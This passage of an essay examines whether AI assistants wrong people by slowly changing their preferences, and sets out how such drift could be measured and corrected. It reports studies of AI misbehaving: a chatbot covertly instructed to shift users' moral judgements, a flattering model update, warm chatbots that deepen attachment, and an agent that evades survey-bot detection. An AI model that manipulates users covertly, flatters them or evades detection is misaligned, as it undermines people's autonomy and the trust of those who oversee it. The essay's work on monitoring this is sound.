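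The remaining possibility is to ask what an informed person who had never been under the assistant's influence would think. An AI cannot improve this person's verdict by changing its users, which is an advantage over asking the users themselves. But everyone has been under some influence. A judge who grew up in a society that prizes independence would probably condemn the assistant, while one from a strict religious community might see nothing wrong with obedience. Information would not settle the matter, because both judges could know exactly how healthy, rich and sociable the population was and still disagree about how much making one's own choices is worth.

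An AI could try to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that these informed preferences can also change, so the AI would still have to decide which ones to follow.

John Stuart Mill suggested that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Some members of the population could therefore try living without the assistant for a year. But if they had never practised making decisions, the year might be miserable, and they would return to the assistant because they lacked a skill. Their return wouldn't show what they would prefer with more practice. An adult of today who tried the assistant for a year would have an advantage over them, because she could still fall back on her old skills. Neither trial would be fair, but together they would be more informative than a satisfaction survey.

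### Whether a kind master still wrongs people

The philosopher Robert Sparrow looks at who has power over people instead of asking what they want. He starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might keep us as pets, and argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. Even a pet with a loving owner runs around the house only because the owner allows it.

Sparrow relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the US Republican Party. In Philip Pettit's version, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. It doesn't have to use this power, so a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree. The population that prefers guidance might likewise be unfree even if all the advice were excellent, because the assistant or its owner could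 change the advice at will.

One obvious reply is that power can be made answerable. Governments constantly interfere in people's lives, but Pettit does not think a democratic state dominates its citizens if they can effectively contest what it does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* likewise holds that people must be able to challenge an AI system's important decisions through recognised procedures, and that this requirement must not be traded off against efficiency. Courts and regulators can currently order a company to change or withdraw a chatbot.

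Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for people's own goals. But he argues that citizens can contest a government's decisions because, in the last resort, they can overthrow it, whereas a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to restrain it. Even if it promised to consult people, it could break the promise. This argument is convincing for a system that nobody could stop, but much less so for present assistants, whose owners are more likely than the assistants themselves to hold that kind of power over people.

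Preference drift is also a problem for the reply. A right to complain protects people only if someone uses it, and people who have come to prefer guidance might rarely want to. An independent body would then have to object on their behalf.

Domination explains well how a caretaker can wrong contented people, and the explanation does not depend on anyone's preferences. But we cannot use it to determine which changes in preferences are bad. A dominating caretaker could teach people to be kinder, and an assistant under perfect democratic control could teach them to be cruel if the majority approved.

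### The case for letting people change

Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. Parents teach children to share long before the children can agree to it, and schools try to produce tolerant citizens. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desires back to Aristotle, and add that health campaigns try to change what smokers want. An AI tutor that tried to leave its pupils' values alone would still influence them by what it praised, explained and left out.

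Moral progress is also a form of preference drift. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. If the Americans of 1958 could have locked in their descendants' values, most of them would presumably have prevented this change. The change looks like progress only by today's values, but a person who rejects those values as a standard cannot use them to condemn what people may come to want in 2100.

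Individuals also have reasons not to let their present preferences decide everything. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot rely on her present preferences alone, because she doesn't know what the life is like and may not keep them once she is a parent. Paul suggests she can choose partly on whether she wants to find out who she would become. An assistant that steered people away from anything likely to change them would deprive them of such discoveries.

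In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to their past, present and future selves. In a simplified example, a man's present self scores a life of guidance at −10, and the self he would become scores it at +6. Refusing scores zero for both. If the present self has weight w and the future self has the rest, he should accept if:

−10w + 6(1 − w) > 0

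This is true whenever w is below 0.375. Giving all the weight to the present self would rule out any change he now dislikes, however much he would later value it, while considering only the future self would reward whoever could make him easiest to please. Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves. The method is riskier when used by a caretaker who can decide which future self's preferences will count.

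These are good reasons to reject the idea that all drift is harmful, but they are weaker as a defence of any particular AI system. Parents disagree with one another, lose most of their control as their children grow up, and usually have to deal with the adults they have raised. A company whose assistant advises millions of children may push them all in one direction, has a commercial interest in what they come to want, and can keep influencing them after they grow up.

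### Telling education from manipulation

Whether a change in someone's preferences is acceptable probably depends on how it comes about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For instance, a man may want to enjoy exercise but object to an app that gets him there by making him ashamed of his body.

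The table lists features that could separate education from manipulation. Real teaching often has some of the features on the manipulative side, so the features in the table are better treated as evidence than as a definition.

| Feature | Education | Manipulation | Can outsiders observe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | Still works when people know its aim | Often depends on hiding the aim | Yes, by telling some people the aim and comparing them with others |
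| Reasons | Gives true information that people can check | Uses falsehoods, pressure or selective facts | Mostly, from records of conversations |
| Weaknesses | Takes more care with vulnerable people | Exploits their vulnerability | Mostly, by comparing how a system treats different users |
| Alternatives | Introduces people to opposing views | Steers them away from other sources | Mostly, from the same records |
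| Independence | Leaves people better able to judge alone | Leaves them needing more guidance | Yes, but tests may take years |
| Purpose | Aims at the person's good | Aims at someone else's gain | Partly, from what developers reward |
| Ownership | People make the values their own | The values remain someone else's | No |

No single feature, such as secrecy or falsehood, is enough to determine whether changing people's preferences wrongs them. The Chinese government was open about wanting its textbooks to change students' beliefs, and warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on them. A system can also mislead someone by carefully choosing which true statements to make.

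Some organisations could start recording these features now. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes measures such as logging interactions where manipulation is a risk, telling users when an output is meant to influence them, and collecting complaints about manipulation. It also calls for each organisation to define what separates legitimate influence from manipulation in its own setting. This is practical, but it lets the caretaker set the standard by which others judge it.

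The assistant in the imagined population could be open, truthful and gentle with vulnerable users, and so do well on almost every row, yet still leave people unable to decide anything without it. If people could make sound decisions alone, knew others who lived differently and still preferred guidance, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them. If they couldn't decide alone, their preference would be much closer to the fox's belief that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

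## How harmful drift could be detected and acted on

Nobody can judge whether a change in people's preferences wrongs them until somebody notices it, and slow changes are hard to notice. Suppose AI use adds 0.02 standard deviations a year to people's wish to be told what to do. After one year, the average person's wish would be about as strong as that of someone at the 51st percentile at the start. After 25 years, about one generation, it would match that of someone at the 69th percentile at the start.

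To detect such a change and link it to AI, a monitor would need a dated baseline, outcomes that AI developers don't control, a comparison group, repeated measurements over decades, and analysts with no stake in the result. Existing surveys and trials provide some of these.

### How many people a monitor would need

The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² = 15.7/d²

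Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d (80 per cent power).

To detect a drift of 0.02 standard deviations a year, a monitor would need about 39,000 people per group after one year, 1,570 after five and 390 after ten. Waiting twice as long cuts the number needed to a quarter, but the AI keeps influencing people in the meantime.

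These figures assume that everyone stays in the study, that people's answers are independent of one another, and that one whole group uses AI while the other never does. Real studies need more people:

- **Attrition.** If 10 per cent of participants leave each year, 59 per cent remain after five years, so each group has to start with about 2,660 people instead of 1,570.
- **Clustering.** Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so a second pupil there adds less information than one from elsewhere. If 5 per cent of the variation lies between schools and each school supplies 100 pupils, the number needed rises almost sixfold, to about 9,300 per group.
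- **Self-selection.** Suppose researchers offer an assistant to one group. Only 60 per cent use it, and 20 per cent of the other group get one anyway. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations among users then appears as a gap of only 0.04 between the groups, and detecting it takes about 9,800 people in each.

Together, these three problems would raise the number of people needed from 1,570 to almost 100,000 per group. Measuring the same people before and after would roughly halve the number needed, if each person's two answers correlate at 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the first.

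A larger sample doesn't remove bias. If the people who rely most on AI are also the most likely to stop answering surveys, the surveys will understate how much the population has changed. Recruiting more people from the same few communities also can't make up for having too few communities. If 5 per cent of the variation is between communities, each group needs at least 79 communities to detect a gap of 0.1, however many people live in each. Comparing one country that has AI with one that doesn't would therefore be nearly useless.

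### A baseline from before the change

Darwin noted that nobody can recognise slow change in a breed unless someone measured the breed long before. The World Values Survey provides an earlier measurement of human values, with data since 1981 on people's views of family, work, religion and politics in many countries. One round ran from 2017 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT appeared. The survey can't show how people felt about questions that nobody thought to ask, such as whether an AI assistant should choose their friends.

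A baseline taken after people have started using AI may come too late. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had language models play people with value profiles from the World Values Survey, and measured drift from each simulated person's first two conversations. Drift was rare. On the stricter measure, 1.9 per cent of the simulated people drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent with a small Gemma model. Yet the simulated population's values no longer matched the intended distribution. The people were simulated, but a survey of real people that began after their first few conversations with AI could miss an early change in the same way.

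Surveys can also become misleading when words change their meaning. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned British adults to chatbots that sought a personal relationship or avoided one. On a scale from tool to friend, people whose chatbots sought a relationship rated them 14 points closer to "friend" than the others did. If people start to count chatbots as friends, their answers to a survey question about how many friends they have could suggest less isolation even as they see fewer human beings.

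Survey researchers can partly correct for changing standards by asking everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary person. If people in 2025 call that person lonely and people in 2045 call them sociable, the standard has shifted, provided both groups understood the description the same way.

### Outcomes the developer does not control

Psychologists have tested questionnaires that measure loneliness, well-being, reliance on technology and basic values. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends adapting them to study how chatbots change people. Kirk and colleagues used four such questionnaires, covering social contact, loneliness, well-being, and depression and anxiety.

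Questionnaires alone would not be enough, because people influenced by an AI may judge themselves by standards it has shaped. A monitor could also ask people to do tasks without AI, such as comparing two loans or settling a disagreement, and to keep diaries of whom they spend time with. Like the Innate Health Assessment for dogs, it would assess what a person can do, whether or not the people around them can do it too.

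Software can also estimate loneliness or beliefs from what people write to a chatbot, which is much cheaper than interviewing them. Mitchell and colleagues call such estimates weak approximations, since someone who never mentions a problem may still have it. They also warn that many existing measures have a Western bias.

Like Denton and colleagues, they nevertheless want developers to train AI on long-term measures. This could improve the AI, but it would make the measures less useful for monitoring, because a system trained to lower loneliness scores might learn to change how people answer. Developers could train on one set of measures while an outside body kept another set secret and regularly replaced some of its questions, as exam boards do.

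A monitor should also look at how change is distributed across people, not only at the average. A mean shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everybody changed imperceptibly, or that 2 per cent of people changed by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change.

### People to compare with

Staggered adoption, which made the Chinese textbook study possible, is the most practical source of comparison groups. Governments rarely introduce a technology in every school at once, and they could choose the order by lottery. A five-year gap between the first and last districts would be far more informative than a one-year gap.

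Randomly assigning individuals to use or avoid AI gives the clearest evidence of whether it causes a change, but people will seldom agree to avoid AI for years. People who already choose not to use it can be compared with users for longer. The two groups probably differ in religion, age or attitude to technology, and measuring both at the start corrects for a difference only if it stays constant. If the groups would have diverged by 0.01 standard deviations a year even without AI, the estimate would be wrong by half of the drift in this example.

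The groups of people not exposed to AI are already shrinking. About 50 per cent of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) points out that users can also influence people who never use the technology. If non-users pick up half of a change that AI causes in users, researchers comparing the two groups will see only half of it and will need four times as many people to detect it.

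Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether AI looks harmful can depend on the comparison. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional subjects with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The political conversations seem to have helped, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation.

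### Decades of answers from real people

National panels that survey the same people for decades already exist. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln used one to follow East Germans' preferences from 1997 to 2017. A panel can show who changed and when, while a survey of new people each year shows only that the average changed.

Panels also depend on real people answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to fill in surveys like a human respondent. The agent evaded detection 99.8 per cent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

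This shows what such agents can do, but not how often people use them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of chatbots on nearly all commonly used survey platforms. The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of responses.

Even a small share of AI-written answers would matter to a monitor looking for small changes. If AI wrote 5 per cent of the answers, and these differed from human answers by 0.4 standard deviations on average, the survey average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. That equals a year of the drift in the example, even though no person's answers had changed.

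*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment with 250 respondents, recommends telling people clearly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, and recording keystrokes to detect pasted text. Some AI agents admitted they were AI when asked, but people who intend to cheat could choose agents that won't admit it. Long-term monitoring should therefore include in-person interviews with at least some participants, with their devices put away.

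### Judges whose standards may have moved

The people who analyse the results should not depend on an AI company for their pay or for permission to publish. Analysts at universities and government institutes can meet this condition more easily than a developer's own staff. But even independent analysts may come to see a harm as normal after living with it for twenty years.

One safeguard is to archive a fixed set of interviews and have each new group of judges rate them along with the new ones, without knowing which are which. If they rated the old interviews more leniently than earlier judges had, analysts would know that standards had changed, and by how much. AI judges would need the same check whenever a company updated the model.

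### What the Claude conversations show

Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests. A larger one then rated the potential for distortion in the rest, from "none" to "severe".

| Measure | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
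| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, health and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

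The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent came within one level of a human judge's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. A Claude model rated conversations with Claude, so it may have shared some blind spots with the model it was rating.

A bigger problem for detecting drift is that the study counts conversations rather than following people. Someone who has 500 conversations a year, each with a 0.076 per cent chance of severe potential to distort beliefs, has about a 32 per cent chance of at least one such conversation that year. But if a few people account for most of these conversations, nearly everyone else has none. The study can't distinguish between these two cases, which call for different responses.

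Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers had to measure trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. But if improved models gave users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they were no more common overall.

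A developer could run such a study every month to find out quickly whether a new model behaves worse. But the developer could not tell from the results whether users' values were changing, because it would not know what users valued beforehand or what they did afterwards.

### Trials of influence on users

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers, some from the UK government's AI Security Institute, altered the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They asked 2,028 adults to talk to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent completed the trial.

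At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people with the warmer versions scored 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future, and they felt sadder when conversations ended. In the separate group that had only one conversation, warmth made no clear difference to how much people wanted companionship a month later. So repeated use seems to have made people want AI more even as they enjoyed it less.

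In 23 per cent of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, one more would show this pattern. They classified participants based on trends over a few weeks and do not present the pattern as a diagnosis of addiction.

The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional health, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way. A trial this precise would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. A drift of 0.02 a year would take three and a half years to produce that difference, so the trial was large enough to be useful but far too short to detect such a drift reliably.

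Another trial from the institute suggests that people often act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 British adults who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5 per cent of a control group that had talked about hobbies. The personal advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the chat about hobbies.

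Chatbots can also shift moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed its purpose.

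The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. The researchers report that their checks ruled out this tendency as the explanation for the shift. But the experiment was small, and it measured opinions on specific acts that people had just discussed, which may not reflect their wider values.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes an ongoing randomised trial that tests whether prolonged use of language models changes how people see one another.

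### What European law gives researchers

Most records of how people use AI belong to the companies that provide it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers who meet certain criteria can ask a company for data that is already public, and those who pass stricter vetting can request internal data.

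The second route opened on 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). It covers research into "systemic risks", including effects on mental health and risks to minors. The European Commission met companies in May 2026 to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess risks, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data from January 2027.

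It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The decision is based on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may get data about the sources ChatGPT cites but little about the advice it gives. The strictest rules also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a companion app with a million devoted users would be exempt.

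### Which methods could detect slow change

A national survey of 3,000 people per round could detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations between two rounds, so it would detect the example's drift within four years. It could not show that AI caused the drift. Trials can show whether it did, but those run so far have been too short.

| Method | What it can detect | Could it detect slow population change? |
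| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-running national surveys | Changes in stated values | Yes, but without showing the cause |
| Conversation study by Sharma and colleagues | Risky patterns in one company's chats | No, because it doesn't follow people |
| Trial by Kirk and colleagues | Effects of four weeks of use | Not yet, but the design could if it ran for years |
| Trial by Luettgau and colleagues | Effects of one conversation | No |
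| Experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues | Large, quick shifts in moral judgement | No |
| Data access under EU law | How a large service behaves and what it shows people | Only when linked to surveys of the same users |

The most promising approach would be to combine panel surveys with randomized rollouts. An existing panel could ask its members for permission to link their answers to records of their AI use, while schools or public services introduced assistants in a random order. The panel would provide a baseline and long-term follow-up, and the random order would help show whether the assistants caused any changes.

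Simulations are no substitute for studying real users. Mitchell and colleagues note that simulated users start to behave unrealistically over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

### Who could order a correction

Measuring drift protects people only if someone with the power to correct it acts on the results. Developers can act fastest. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But a developer may hesitate to withdraw a version that users like, and users might strongly like a version that has caused them to drift.

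The European Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, but it must show a breach, and no rule prohibits shifting a population's values by 0.02 standard deviations a year. According to the Virginia report, American state legislatures introduced about 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 became law. Education ministries and health services could act without new legislation by requiring outside monitoring in their contracts.

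Voters are the final safeguard in a democracy, but the AI may have changed their preferences. This is a strong reason to decide in advance what evidence should trigger a response. Citizens could set these rules while many of them still remember life without AI, and later citizens could revise them openly.

### Thresholds set in advance

Clinical trials offer a model for monitoring AI. An independent committee reviews the results during a trial and can recommend stopping it under rules agreed beforehand. People monitoring an AI could likewise agree on graded responses. For example, if people with an assistant fell behind a comparison group in making decisions unaided, a gap of 0.05 standard deviations might lead to an investigation, 0.1 to a pause in expansion to new schools, and 0.2 to withdrawal of the feature responsible. If the gap grew by 0.02 standard deviations a year, it would reach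 these thresholds after about two and a half, five and ten years.

The thresholds have to suit the monitor's sample size. With 1,570 people per group, the monitor would have less than a one-in-three chance of confirming a gap of 0.05. It would need about 6,300 people per group for an 80 per cent chance.

False alarms are also likely. If a monitor tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent even if AI has no effect. Stricter tests would prevent most of these, but would nearly double the number of people needed per group, from 1,570 to about 3,000. More false alarms are acceptable when the response is minor, such as publishing the result and repeating the measurement, than when it is withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

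Rules should also settle who has to prove what. If a regulator must prove harm before acting, the developer benefits for as long as the evidence is uncertain. Requiring developers to prove the absence of long-term harm before release would keep almost everything off the market, because a model would be obsolete long before a twenty-year trial ended. A compromise would allow release but shift the burden of proof to the developer once a threshold is crossed.

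### Keeping a way back

Rival providers make correction easier if their systems really differ. People could switch away from a harmful assistant, and researchers could compare the users of different ones. A public body could fund an assistant that earned nothing from keeping people online, though the assistant would need protection from the government's wish to influence citizens.

A right to stop using an AI assistant has to include a human alternative for essential services, because people can't easily give up an assistant if their bank, school and doctor are available only through one. People would also need to take their records with them. Even then, leaving may be hard. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues found users who were distressed just by limits on the number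 of messages. Gradual withdrawal with human support may be kinder than a sudden shutdown.

Communities that live without AI, or with much less of it, could preserve skills and ways of life that others might later want back. They could also serve as comparison groups for detecting harmful drift, but only if there were many of them. Adults would have to be free to leave, and children would need enough education to have a real choice. No government should keep people in such a community for the sake of an experiment. Under a milder arrangement, communities could volunteer to postpone particular uses, such as AI companions for children, for five years at a time.

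Companies can make deployment more reversible by keeping old models and introducing new ones region by region. But the German evidence suggests that restoring an old model does not reverse the new model's effects on its users, so it is safer to act while only a few people have used the new one. Institutions also need to keep the human staff and skills they would rely on if they withdrew an AI system, such as teachers who could take over from a school's AI tutors.

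### Costs, privacy and withheld benefits

Interviewing 20,000 people a year at an assumed £300 each would cost £6 million, which a wealthy country could easily afford. Denton and colleagues point out that diary and panel studies are hard to scale up and that their findings rarely influence how developers build models. Funding measurement would therefore achieve little unless developers had to respond to the results.

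Privacy is a harder problem. A record linking people's conversations with their values over decades would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques that analyse data without collecting it all in one place, or that add random noise to each person's data. In a simple version of the second, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, then answers truthfully on heads and randomly on tails. No single answer reveals much, but any difference between two groups appears half as large, so the study needs about four times as many people to detect it.

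Mitchell and colleagues also recommend renewing consent throughout a long study, which matters most for people who joined as children. Each renewal would increase attrition by giving participants another chance to leave, but monitoring meant to protect people's control over their own lives should allow them to do so.

It may be unfair to withhold something useful from a comparison group. A pupil with no mathematics teacher may lose a lot by waiting five years for an AI tutor. Withholding is easier to defend when there are too few places for everyone, because a lottery is then at least as fair as any other way of allocating them. It is also easier to defend when the benefit is doubtful, as it was for personal advice in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. Where the benefit is clear, researchers could give everyone the tutor and vary only one feature, such as how readily it gives answers or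 how warmly it talks.

### Monitors that enforce old values

A monitor could itself become a caretaker if officials treated the baseline as the correct set of values and so tried to reverse every departure from it. A monitor that used Americans' values in 1958 as its standard would have flagged rising approval of interracial marriage as harmful drift.

Tomašev and colleagues compare an assistant that pulls people towards their old values with an established model of opinion in which everyone stays partly tied to their first view. In that model the first view stays fixed, whereas the assistant updates its record of people's values. A monitor with a fixed baseline would be more like the older model. If it pulled people towards their 2022 values as strongly as experience pulled them towards values that suit their present circumstances, then in a simple extension of the DeepMind equations they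 would settle halfway between the two and stay there for as long as the monitor kept pulling.

To avoid this, officials would have to use the baseline to measure change without treating it as a target. If a change crossed a threshold, they would first ask whether education or manipulation had caused it, and whether it had also occurred among people who used a different assistant or none. A shift that followed open argument and left people able to change their minds again would need no correction, even if the older members of the panel disliked it.

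Thresholds for abilities, such as making decisions unaided, are easier to defend than thresholds for opinions, because the abilities are useful to people with very different values. Ability thresholds still favour independence over obedience, which some communities would reject. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. A monitor should have to answer the same questions. Its mandate could expire every ten years unless renewed by a new panel that included both people who had grown up with AI assistants and people who had not.
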